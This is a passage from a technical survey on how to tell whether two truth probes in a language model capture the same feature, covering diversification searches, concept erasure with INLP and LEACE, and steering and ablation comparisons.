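For squared loss, a linear probe can be found without iterative training. If N is the second-moment matrix of the target inputs, the average squared difference between the two probes' target scores is dᵀNd, and d must satisfy dᵀMd ≤ ε to stay within the tolerance. The d that maximizes this difference lies along the leading eigenvector of M⁻¹N, and the maximum is ε times the corresponding eigenvalue. In the example with variances of 0.0001 and 1, the eigenvalue is 10,000 and the largest average squared difference is 100, which corresponds to a typical score change of 10. If M has no inverse, the researcher can use M + λI instead, but the tolerance then applies to the penalized loss.

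### D-BAT and DivDis

Two methods from 2022 carry out this kind of search for neural networks. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another in a method called D-BAT. The first model is an ordinary classifier. The second has an additional penalty on each target input:

A = −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer independently from its probabilities. The penalty is 1.71 if both models give a probability of 0.9, but falls to 0.20 if the second gives 0.1 instead.

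Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two yes-or-no features, such as color and shape, both match the label perfectly in the training data, and the first model uses only color. If the target inputs include the mismatched combinations, the optimal second model uses only shape. In one experiment, each training image showed either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. The test images paired digits and vehicles at random, and the label depended on the vehicle. An ordinary classifier scored 50%, which is chance, while the better of two D-BAT models scored 73%. That score fell to 58% when the unlabeled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

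DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several classifiers, called heads, together on top of one shared network. It minimizes the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target inputs, which is how much one answer reveals about the other. It doesn't reward complete disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer may rely on the same feature. If each head answers "true" half the time, the mutual information is one bit when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they are independent and so agree on half the inputs. A further penalty keeps the share of "true" answers near an expected value, so a head can't create disagreement by giving every target input the same label.

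Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. Every training image showed a water bird on water or a land bird on land. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of classifiers. The researchers needed few labels to choose the better head, because they labeled the images on which the heads differed most. On a version of the digit-and-vehicle task, one label was enough.

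Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, also use labels where two models disagree. They find which model does worse on the disputed inputs, then move its predictions toward the labels and the average of all the models. This can make a set of models more consistent, but it removes the disagreements that distinguish them, so features should be counted before the correction.

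The choice of unlabeled inputs strongly affects both search methods. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the misleading feature matched the correct label in the unlabeled data. D-BAT worked best when they never matched, and DivDis worked best when they matched half the time. Moving away from these proportions reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

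The same would apply to a search for a truth probe that starts from a popular-opinion probe. The two probes would disagree as much as possible only if every target statement were a popular error or an unpopular truth. They would be independent only if they matched on half the statements. On ordinary text, where they might match on 97%, a truth probe would still have about 0.81 bits of mutual information with the popular-opinion probe, so DivDis could reduce its penalty further by finding a feature unrelated to either truth or popular opinion. A researcher who suspects a particular pair of features should therefore make sure the method and the target inputs suit each other, by changing either one.

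### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should include probes that the labeled data can't distinguish from the best one. Suppose two equally accurate probes disagree on 50 of 1,000 labeled statements. The difference between their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7, so a gap of 0.7 percentage points could easily be chance. A tolerance of 0.1 points would exclude many probes because of differences that could be chance, while one of 5 points would admit probes that are clearly worse.

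Reporting disagreement at several tolerances is safer than reporting it at one. Apicella and colleagues used ten, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ambiguity (the share of images on which any two networks in the set disagree) reached about 50% and leveled off at moderate tolerances. A typical pair of networks may have disagreed on fewer images than that.

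For linear probes with squared loss, the largest score change grows only with the square root of the tolerance. In the earlier example, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 still allows a typical change of 1 on the new inputs, which is enough to change some answers. A stricter tolerance therefore does little to reduce aliasing. Adding separating inputs to the fitting data works better because moving the probe along the relevant direction then increases the loss more.

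### Disagreements that the search creates

A flexible enough search will find disagreement even if the activations contain only one truth-like feature. With 8,192 dimensions, 2,000 fitting statements and 3,000 target inputs, a linear probe can usually classify every fitting statement correctly and still contradict the first probe on every target input. Such a probe may have memorized the inputs, so the procedure measures loss on held-out statements and disagreement on target inputs that the search did not use.

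Another kind of artefact passes that check. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a badly chosen target set can introduce a new shortcut, because recognizing the target inputs may be easier than learning a different feature. If the fitting statements all end with a period and the target inputs all end with a question mark, a probe can put a large weight on the punctuation. It will classify the fitting statements as before and give every target input the same answer, even those it has never seen. Mixing some inputs in the target format into the labeled data raises the training loss of a probe that uses this shortcut.

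The search may also find a direction that the language model doesn't use, and only an intervention can show this. An unused direction can still matter to someone choosing which answers to trust, if ordinary training could produce a probe that relies on it.

Benoit and colleagues proved that variety alone does not guarantee finding the right answers. With eight target inputs, for example, fifteen models can all fit the training data and each pair can disagree on at least half the target inputs, while no model is right on more than half. In their experiments, training more than two models gave no meaningful improvement. A long list of disagreeing probes is therefore weak evidence of many features. The evidence is stronger if repeated searches with new samples find probes that disagree on the same statements, and if someone can name the property behind the disagreements and predict them on newly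 written examples.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no disagreement may have missed some. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* notes that any finite sample of models underestimates predictive multiplicity. The optimizer may have stopped too early, or the target inputs may contain no cases that separate the features, like the ally trials in Jayabahu's game.

When a search finds no disagreement among linear probes with squared loss, the eigenvalue calculation can guarantee that little exists. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹N is 2 and the tolerance is 0.01. Then the mean squared difference between the best probe's target scores and those of any other probe in the Rashomon set is at most 0.02. If the best probe scores every target input at least 1 away from the cutoff, changing an answer takes a squared difference of at least 1, so no probe in the set can disagree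 with the best probe on more than 2% of the target inputs. This guarantee covers only that layer, those target inputs and probes within the tolerance.

Without such a guarantee, a researcher can test the search on a disagreement known to exist. In the ally and rival game, for example, the researcher can fit the first probe on ally trials, use unlabeled rival trials as the target inputs, and check whether the search finds both a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks the prescribed answer. If the search misses a difference this large, its failure to find one elsewhere is little evidence that none exists.

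## Removing one probe's information and refitting the other

Another way to compare two probes is to remove the information probe A uses from the activations, then train a new linear probe to predict the labels probe B assigns. If the new probe fails, the removal also eliminated everything a linear probe could use to predict B's labels. If it succeeds, the activations still contain information about B's labels that A's labels don't account for. This is the test for the "same information" criterion, and its result depends heavily on the removal method.

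### Three ways to remove a label

The simplest removal subtracts each activation's component along a probe's direction:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Then w·x′ is zero for every input, so the old probe gives every statement the same score. But a new probe can use other directions. In the first section's example, the true and false averages differ by (1, 1), the variances within each class are 4 and 1, and the best probe has weights (0.25, 1). That probe puts the class averages 1.12 standard deviations apart, which gives 71% accuracy if the scores are normally distributed. After the projection, the averages still differ by (0.71, −0.18). A refitted probe puts them 0.37 standard deviations apart, which gives 57% accuracy.

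Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat this step in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier, project out its direction, and train another on what remains, stopping when no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. They prove that the successive directions are orthogonal. In one test, they classified word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) as male-biased or female-biased. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so INLP can leave information about the label that nonlinear classifiers can use.

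Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender information with a single projection, by projecting out the difference between the class means. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. It takes longer because its classifier, a support vector machine, is fitted mainly to the points near the boundary between the classes. Projecting out the resulting direction can leave most of the points in the two classes well separated. The number of rounds therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the data.

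Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the linear erasure that changes the activations least. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), first rescales the activations so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no covariances. It then projects out the difference of means in the rescaled space and reverses the rescaling. With δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ for the difference of means and μ for the overall average, the three steps combine into

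x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is proportional to the score of the covariance-corrected probe from the first section, and LEACE moves the activation along δ by that amount. In the example, with equal classes and an overall average of zero, the fraction is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. For the activation (3, 1), LEACE subtracts 1.4 from each entry, giving (1.6, −0.4). Projecting out δ directly would give (1, −1). Both methods make the class averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations less, with an average squared change of 2.1 compared with 3.0 for the direct projection.

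### What equal averages guarantee

LEACE relies on a theorem that holds for any convex loss, such as squared loss or logistic loss. If true and false statements have the same average activation, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never below the loss at their average score.

Because the class averages coincide, any linear probe has the same average score, s̄, on true statements and on false ones. Since the loss is convex, replacing every true statement's score with s̄ can't raise the average loss on true statements. The same holds for false statements. So giving every statement the score s̄ results in an average loss at least as low as the probe's.

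Accuracy is not a convex loss, and it can stay well above 50% even when the two classes have the same average. Suppose nine true statements score +1 and one scores −9, while nine false statements score −1 and one scores +9. Both classes average zero, yet a cutoff at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class. They propose replacing each average with a Tukey median, a central point that depends on how many points lie on each side of it. This guarantees a minimum number of classification errors, but for 2,000 statements per class in 4,096 dimensions, that minimum is one.

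The theorem also covers only data in which true and false statements have equal average activations. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic regression probe refitted on the statements used to fit the eraser gives every statement the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. That result is no evidence about new statements, for which the estimated averages will be slightly wrong. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false fitting statements, and activations that vary in about 100 directions, the remaining gap between the classes is around 0.45 standard deviations. An ideal probe could still reach about 59% accuracy on new statements.

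### Roger's two removals and Mennen's reply

Roger applied two of these removals to the same activations in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Projecting out the direction of a CCS probe trained on all datasets lowered the next CCS probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA only from 92% to 91%. He repeated this step to get his twenty probes, following an idea of Nora Belrose's. Projecting out the difference of means instead reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

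Roger inferred that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, and that the many good probes were not due to "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. Burns found the result encouraging and took it as a sign that the model has just one truth-like feature in the functional sense.

Alex Mennen objected that data can be highly redundant about a variable and still lose all information about it when one direction is removed. In his example, every entry of an activation holds the same variable X plus its own small noise. With 20 entries, X equal to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe that reads any single entry is 97.7% accurate. Deleting that entry leaves 19 others that are just as good. The 20 single-entry probes are orthogonal and nearly interchangeable, but projecting out (1, 1, …, 1), which subtracts the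 average of the entries from each entry, removes X completely.

The number of successful rounds in this example depends on how the probes are fitted. A method that picks out one entry per round can continue for 20 rounds. Logistic regression would put roughly equal weight on all the entries, so projecting out its direction would remove nearly everything at once. As Mennen noted, CCS training does not favor the average of the entries, because it rewards good answers regardless of how much information projecting out the direction would remove.

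He also argued that, for any score v·x, projecting out one direction is always enough to remove the score's linear traces, however many entries carry it. Another score w·x is uncorrelated with v·x if wᵀΣv = 0, which means that w is orthogonal to Σv. Projecting out Σv leaves only scores of that kind. For the best linear probe, v = Σ⁻¹δ, so Σv is δ, the difference of means.

Roger replied that he and Mennen meant different things by redundancy. He accepted that many directions carry correlated copies of the label, in the toy examples and in real data. He had wanted to rule out a stronger kind, in which no single direction would contain all the information. Mennen answered that testing for this stronger kind would only measure how nonlinear the feature is. Another commenter built artificial data with two separately predictive dimensions, found that removing the difference of means made every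 linear classifier fail, and suggested that Roger's result might be a fact about linear algebra. Roger agreed that it was not specific to neural networks but pointed to the exceptions with outliers.

Mennen's side has the stronger argument, because the same removal also succeeds when there are clearly two features. Suppose an activation has two entries, each matching the truth label on 90% of statements, with independent errors. Probes that read the two entries disagree on 18% of statements, so they count as two features. The difference of means points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves only the difference between the entries. That difference is zero when the entries agree, and when they disagree it is equally likely to be positive or negative, whether the statement is true or false. Every linear probe for truth then performs at chance.

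Steady accuracy from one round to the next is no better evidence of copies. In another of Mennen's examples, x and y are independent standard normal variables, and the feature is x² + y². Knowing x changes the best estimate of the feature from 2 to x² + 1. After x is removed, y is exactly as informative as x was, but about a different part of the feature, y².

Successfully removing one direction therefore supports only the claim that a linear probe can no longer predict a particular label on a particular set of activations. Any number of features could have contributed to that label. Roger's removal also couldn't distinguish between his probes, because it erased the label that all of them were meant to predict.

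### Erasing A's labels and recovering B's

A more informative test is to remove from the activations the information that predicts probe A's answers, right or wrong, and then check whether probe B's answers can still be predicted. Burns suggested something close to the first step, which was to sort statements by a CCS probe's answers and take the difference between the mean activations of the resulting groups.

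1. Record the labels that A and B give to a large set of inputs, and split the inputs in half.
2. On the first half, fit LEACE to A's labels. Apply it to both halves.
3. Train a new linear probe on the erased first half to predict B's labels.
4. On the second half, measure the correlation between the new probe's scores and B's labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with no removal, and again after removing as many random directions as LEACE removed.
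6. Exchange A and B.

Step 5 includes a random removal because any removal can change results for reasons unrelated to the label. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP improved the match between word-vector distances and human similarity judgments more than their own single projection did. When they added random projections after their own, they got the same improvement as INLP, so the extra rounds of INLP had helped for reasons that had little to do with gender. One random direction among thousands is a weak control, however, so it is fairer to draw it from the space in which the activations mostly vary.

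In the three-coordinate example, each activation is (t, t, o), where t is +1 or −1 for truth and o is +1 or −1 for popular opinion. Erasing probe 1's labels subtracts t·(1, 1, 0.9) and leaves (0, 0, o − 0.9t). No linear score then correlates with probe 2's labels, but the remaining coordinate has a correlation of 0.44 with probe 3's. If a random direction is removed instead, a linear probe can still recover both sets of labels perfectly. Probes 1 and 2 therefore hold the same information, and probe 3 holds some that they don't.

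A correlation of 0.44 is the highest possible value here. Erasing A's information leaves only scores that are uncorrelated with A's labels. If A's and B's labels have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between any such score and B's labels can be at most √(1 − ρ²). For truth and popular opinion, ρ is 0.9 and the limit is 0.44. For two probes that agree on 99% of inputs and label half of them "true", the limit is 0.20. A researcher who compares the result with 1 instead of this limit will conclude too readily that two probes have found the same feature.

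Accuracy would be misleading in this test. The coordinate o − 0.9t is ±0.1 when truth and opinion match and ±1.9 when they differ, always with the same sign as o, so a cutoff at zero recovers popular opinion perfectly. Since opinion matches truth on 95% of inputs, the same cutoff also labels truth with 95% accuracy, even after a perfect linear erasure of truth. The class averages are still equal because the large values on the 5% of inputs where opinion is wrong cancel the small values on the rest.

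Fitting noise causes the opposite mistake. B's labels depend partly on quirks of B's own weights, and erasing A's labels doesn't remove that dependence. The table gives the highest correlation a linear score can have with B's labels after the erasure, using the noisy probes from the section on predictions, which are each 92% accurate. The calculation assumes that truth, popular opinion and each probe's noise have their own coordinates.

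| Refits averaged into each probe | Both read truth | A reads truth, B reads popular opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

When each probe is fitted only once, a noisy copy of A looks almost as separate from A as popular opinion does. Averaging a few refits of each probe before the test solves this, as it did for agreement rates. It also helps to erase A's labels and then try to recover the labels of a refit of A on separate data. This shows what result to expect from a copy.

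If two yes-or-no labels are associated, no linear erasure can hide the first label both overall and within each group defined by the second while keeping any linear signal for the second, as He and colleagues prove. In the example, the erasure hides truth overall. But among widely believed statements, the remaining coordinate is 0.1 for true ones and 1.9 for false ones, so a probe trained only on that group can separate them perfectly.

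He and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from chest X-ray representations. Having a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. An attack on the erased representations did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis, yet chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. So a refitted probe's success in recovering B's labels doesn't show that A's information is gone. It is safer to repeat the test separately on the statements that A classifies as true and those it classifies as false, since a real second feature should predict B's labels on new statements in at least one group.

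### Truth directions at several levels of generality

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for truth directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one. They first trained a probe on all their datasets together, projected out its direction, and repeated this to get five mutually orthogonal directions. All five were accurate across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

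They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and ran INLP on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others. The procedure makes that outcome likely because it removes directions that transfer before fitting single domains, but the remaining directions couldn't have been accurate in their own domains if no information had been left there.

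The five general directions are weak evidence of five features. Mennen's example has only one variable to find, but repeated projection can still return several orthogonal, accurate directions if each fit relies on only some of the entries. The domain-specific directions are better evidence, because they fail in other domains, which shows that they label claims differently. But they may track something other than truth. A language model wrote most of the simple claims and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. For example, a consistent pattern in the wording of the false definitions would produce a domain-specific direction that tracks the wording.

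In a further experiment, they used LEACE to erase the truth label of one domain and retrained probes on all the others. Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, while those for the other domains still worked perfectly in their own domain. A small difference between two domains is enough to produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the features are separate. Suppose the best probe in each domain puts true and false statements 20 standard deviations apart, and the two domains' truth directions are 15 degrees apart in LEACE's rescaled space. Erasing one domain's direction leaves a gap of 20 × sin 15°, or 5.2 standard deviations, in the other. A probe can still reach 99.5% accuracy with that gap, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.97.

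After one domain's information was erased, a probe trained on one of the remaining domains often still worked on some of the others but failed completely on the rest. Which ones failed depended on the domain erased. A single shared truth direction plus one direction specific to each domain wouldn't easily explain this, because transfer should fail everywhere if erasure removed the shared direction.

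Ying and colleagues fitted a model to these results in which each possible group of domains has its own subspace, with a capacity that the fit estimates. The largest capacities went to subspaces shared by three to six domains. Partial overlap is plausible, but the estimated capacities are uncertain. With ten datasets, the model has to estimate 1,023 capacities, one per possible group, and 5,120 weights for how much each probe relies on each group's subspace. Even if they had erased every dataset in turn, they would have had only 1,100 measured AUROCs, so the estimates depend partly on the penalty that favors few subspaces. The model also assumes that erasing a domain removes everything it shares with others. If two domains use one redundantly encoded feature in slightly different proportions, erasing one domain could leave part of the feature readable in the other, and the model would count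 that part as a separate subspace.

### Splitting a direction into shared and specific parts

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, avoid removing directions in sequence. Their method, context-aided representation extraction (CARE), fits the shared and specific parts together. For an activation h from environment z, such as a style of prompt or a source dataset, the score is

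score = w₀·h + r_z·h + b

where w₀ is a direction common to all environments and r_z is a residual for that environment, orthogonal to w₀. They tested CARE on the grammatical number of subjects, harmful requests and toxic text, but not on truth.

CARE's shared direction was often much more robust than an ordinary probe. In the training data, prompt style almost perfectly predicted whether a request was harmful, and the researchers reversed this relationship in the hardest test. On Gemma-2B, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 46.5%, while the shared direction's fell from 91.0% to 81.5%. But on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 44.5%.

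The residuals need more caution, because a direction that works in a single environment may have nothing to do with the concept. On Ministral-3B, CARE's shared direction distinguished singular from plural subjects with 79.4% accuracy in the reversed test, but adding the residuals lowered accuracy to 6.1%. A probe that had learned only which label usually went with each environment would score close to this.

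CARE scales both the shared direction and the residual to length 1, so a residual's length can't show how much it matters. Karlekar and colleagues measure its importance by the swap cost, which is the accuracy lost when each example uses another environment's residual. They tested this measure on artificial data built from GPT-2 activations. The cost was close to zero when only the shared direction carried the concept, modest when both parts did, and large when the environments had conflicting directions. For truth probes from two domains, a swap cost near zero would be a reason to count them as one feature, provided the shared direction is accurate in both domains.

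### Whether a spectrum leaves anything to count

If truth directions range gradually from general to specific, there is no natural number of them, and the count depends on when the researcher stops removing them. In their main text, Ying and colleagues report removing 14 shared directions before searching for specific ones, but captions in their appendix give 21 and 22. None of these numbers measures how many shared truth features the model has.

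Labelings are easier to count than directions, because a given set of probes always produces a whole number of different labelings on a fixed set of inputs, even when the probes' directions blend into one another. That number can change with the inputs. A probe trained on definitions and a probe trained on all ten datasets both do well on simple factual claims, so they might count as one candidate on a test set of such claims. On sycophantic lies, the first is close to chance and the second is accurate, so they are two candidates for anyone who needs to detect those lies.

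## Comparing what the two directions cause

Two probes can give the same answer on every text even though their directions affect the model differently. This happens with probes 1 and 2 in the three-coordinate example, because the output depends only on coordinate 2. To detect such a difference, a researcher has to change an activation while the model is running and observe how the output changes.

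### The test

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation x, giving x + αv. Ablation removes the component of x along v. A fair comparison of two directions uses both:

1. Choose several behaviors to measure. Include one that separates the features the directions might represent, and one that neither direction should affect.
2. Match the strength of the two directions, and choose a range of strengths with both signs.
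3. Steer with each direction, then ablate each one, and record every behavior.
4. Repeat this with no intervention, with a few hundred random directions, and with a refit of each probe on separate data.
5. Set aside any direction whose effects fall within the range of the random ones, because two ineffective directions always look alike.
6. Compare the remaining effects, using a tolerance fixed in advance.

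The table gives invented results for steering a model toward "true" while it reads false statements.

| Behavior | No steering | A | B | C | Middle 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" to "Is this true?" | 10% | 62% | 58% | 60% | 7–13% |
| Answers "yes" to "Is this false?" | 90% | 40% | 43% | 97% | 87–93% |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 77–82% |

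All three directions look the same on the first row, but the second row shows that C makes the model say "yes" to either question, so C isn't a truth direction. A and B have similar effects throughout. With 1,000 statements per row, the 95% intervals for the differences between A and B run from about 0 to 8 points on the first row and −1 to 7 on the second. A and B therefore count as the same at a tolerance of 10 points, but there isn't enough data to establish this at a tolerance of 5.

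Marks and Tegmark encountered this problem in practice. They measured steering by the normalized indirect effect, which is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if it makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and steering raises the average on false statements to 0.38, the effect is (0.38 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.70.

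In LLaMA-2-13B, steering with a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities had an effect of 0.77 on false statements about Spanish words. A difference-of-means direction from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings had an effect of 0.70. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so either feature could explain both results. The correlation was −0.89 for the negated versions, so steering on those would help to separate the two features.

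### Matching the strength

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. If δ is the difference of means, this gives a probe with weights w the steering vector

θ = (w·δ / w·w) w

The push is the component of δ along w, so its length is the length of δ times the cosine between w and δ. A logistic regression direction with a cosine of 0.2 gets a push one fifth as long as the difference of means does. This may explain part of the gap between the two directions' effects in LLaMA-2-13B, where the logistic regression direction from the city statements had an effect of only 0.13, although the probes had very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the difference of means.

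Bajwa and Poesio call this gap between classifying and steering the "read/write dissociation". They trace it to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), where the difference of means also steered toward truthful answers better than logistic regression or CCS. But logistic regression gave the better steering direction in the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

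It is safer to compare directions A and B across many strengths than at one equal length, because activations may vary a hundred times more along one direction than along the other. The comparison should use the whole curve of effect against strength for each direction. If B at strength 5 matches A at strength 1 on every behavior, and the same ratio holds at other strengths, their effects differ only in scale.

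Another solution is to take the size of the change from the data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests directions for a person's birth year by transplanting a component from one prompt to another. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x_base + [v·(x_source − x_base)] v

Suppose the base prompt concerns someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt someone born in the 1980s. A transplant along a direction that the model uses should move the predicted decade toward the 1980s. For truth, the source can be a true statement and the base its false counterpart. In the three-coordinate example, with (1, 1, 1) as the source and (−1, −1, −1) as the base, a transplant along coordinate 2 gives (−1, 1, −1) and changes the output to "true". A transplant along coordinate 1 gives (1, −1, −1) and leaves the output as "false".

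### No intervention and random directions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these controls in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained a probe to recognize correct answers, then used its weights to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at strength −5 and 52% at strength +5. Between those two strengths, the probe direction changed the error rate by 9.1 points, compared with 0.8 for random directions and 0.3 for orthogonal ones. The effect is modest, but it clearly comes from the probe direction rather than from the disturbance that steering causes in any direction.

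Random directions can also affect a model's behavior. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, random pushes of 20 standard deviations barely changed the behavior of LLaMA-7B. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports appreciable effects from orthogonal directions when steering a model's final answers, although the probe directions always had larger effects. It also points out that a model reduced to guessing would change about half its answers on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. A 50% flip rate can therefore mean that steering has only made the model guess. Counting yes-to-no and no-to-yes flips separately helps detect this, because guessing produces both.

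Activations should also vary about as much along the random directions as along the probe's direction. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. The chance that the probe's direction would have a larger effect than all 200 by luck is at most 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Step 5 matters because steering along many directions doesn't have the intended effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model succeed more often, including a probe's weights and a difference of means. Steering changed the model's outputs, but no method consistently changed its success on new questions. Any two of the seven would therefore have looked equivalent if compared only by success rate.

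### What an ablation shows

Researchers often delete a probe's direction and take a large drop in performance as proof that the model needed the information, and almost no drop as proof that it didn't. Jiang tested this practice on small networks that track something as they read, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far (the Parity task) or how deeply a bracket is nested (Dyck).

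In a transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the deletion and 1.000 after refitting the probe. On Parity in Mamba, a network that uses a recurrent state in place of attention, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The information was still there, so neither a large nor a near-zero fall in the model's performance could show whether the model needed it. Jiang illustrates this with an activation (y, y) and a probe that reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). A model that reads the first entry fails even though y is still available, while one that reads the second entry is unaffected even though it needs y.

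Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to collect up to 256 directions and deleted the whole subspace they span. On Parity, two fine-tuned pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy. They lost 0.024 and 0.013 when random subspaces of the same size were deleted. Relative accuracy counts only accuracy above chance, so a loss of 0.71 would take a model from 98% to about 64% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Mamba-130M had lost 0.02% when Jiang deleted only the probe's direction, but that result was uninformative because activations varied no more along this direction than along a random one.

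The contrast with random subspaces is convincing on Parity, but the exact size of the performance drops is uncertain because they varied widely over four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The deletion was also incomplete in most runs, since probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 over the two tasks. On Dyck, deleting a random subspace alone lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42, because 256 directions are a third of its activation space. In one run of a smaller Mamba on Parity, a successful linear erasure did not lower performance, so that model did not need a linear copy at that layer.

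Deleting the whole subspace that linearly encodes truth shows whether the model depends on that information, but it can't distinguish two truth probes because it removes what both detect. Deleting each probe's direction separately can show which copy of the information the model uses. A refitted probe should confirm that the truth label can still be decoded after each deletion. Otherwise, a difference in the results could reflect how much information about truth was lost rather than which direction was deleted.

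When Cho and colleagues erased their direction, the AUROC of probes in five models fell to about 0.5. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. This result does not show whether the models' answers depend on the direction, because a fall in a probe's accuracy is not a causal effect on the model.

### Can orthogonal vectors have the same effect?

The null-space argument of Venkatesh and Kurapath covers only v and v + v₀, where v₀ has no effect on the output, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary pair of orthogonal directions. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry of an activation, (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equivalent even though their cosine is 0.20. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and not equivalent, because only (1, 0) affects the output.

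In one study, researchers compared vectors computed as differences of means with vectors computed as principal components. The cosines between paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The researchers measured the difference in the vectors' effects by Cohen's d, the gap between two average trait scores divided by the standard deviation. It was below 0.27 for all ten pairs and below 0.2, their threshold for equivalence, for eight. They concluded that very different vectors can have equivalent effects on behavior.

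These figures compare text steered with one vector to text steered with the other. The paper states that steering shifted behavior as intended, but it doesn't compare text steered with the principal-component vectors to unsteered text. This matters most for the two sentiment vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which have a cosine of −0.54. For small changes, reversing an effective vector reverses its effect, so two vectors 123 degrees apart that have the same effect may both have no effect on sentiment. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same analysis could have returned a cosine of +0.54.

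An appendix does include the unsteered model, and its results are evidence against equivalence. It measures how far steering moves the logits, the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B, the truthfulness vector moved them by 113. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by a further 118, whereas a vector with no effect on the output would not have moved them at all.

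Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that 118 is less than 166, the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector. The ratio of the two distances is 0.71. But v and a random vector of equal length are about √2 times that length apart, so the ratio would also be about 0.71, or 1/√2, if every direction had the same influence on the output. The ratios for all five traits in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, and the orthogonal vectors moved the logits less than the steering vectors did, but still more than half as much.

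One of their other tests gave a d of about 0.7 when they added an orthogonal vector to the truthfulness vector. They attribute this to a noisier classifier, but calculating d involves dividing by the standard deviation, so extra noise should normally make it smaller. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activations barely vary are the ones that don't affect the output. The proposition holds within its linear approximation, but the experiments don't show that two orthogonal truth directions are causally interchangeable.

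### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that several directions can change a model's answers in *From Directions to Cones*. They gave models simple statements and allowed only the answers "Yes" and "No". They then optimized sets of up to five orthogonal vectors so that adding a vector would turn the answer to a false statement into "Yes", and ablating it would turn the answer to a true statement into "No" while leaving responses to unrelated instructions nearly unchanged.

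All combinations of such vectors with nonnegative weights form a cone. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured how often ablating one made a correct answer wrong.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
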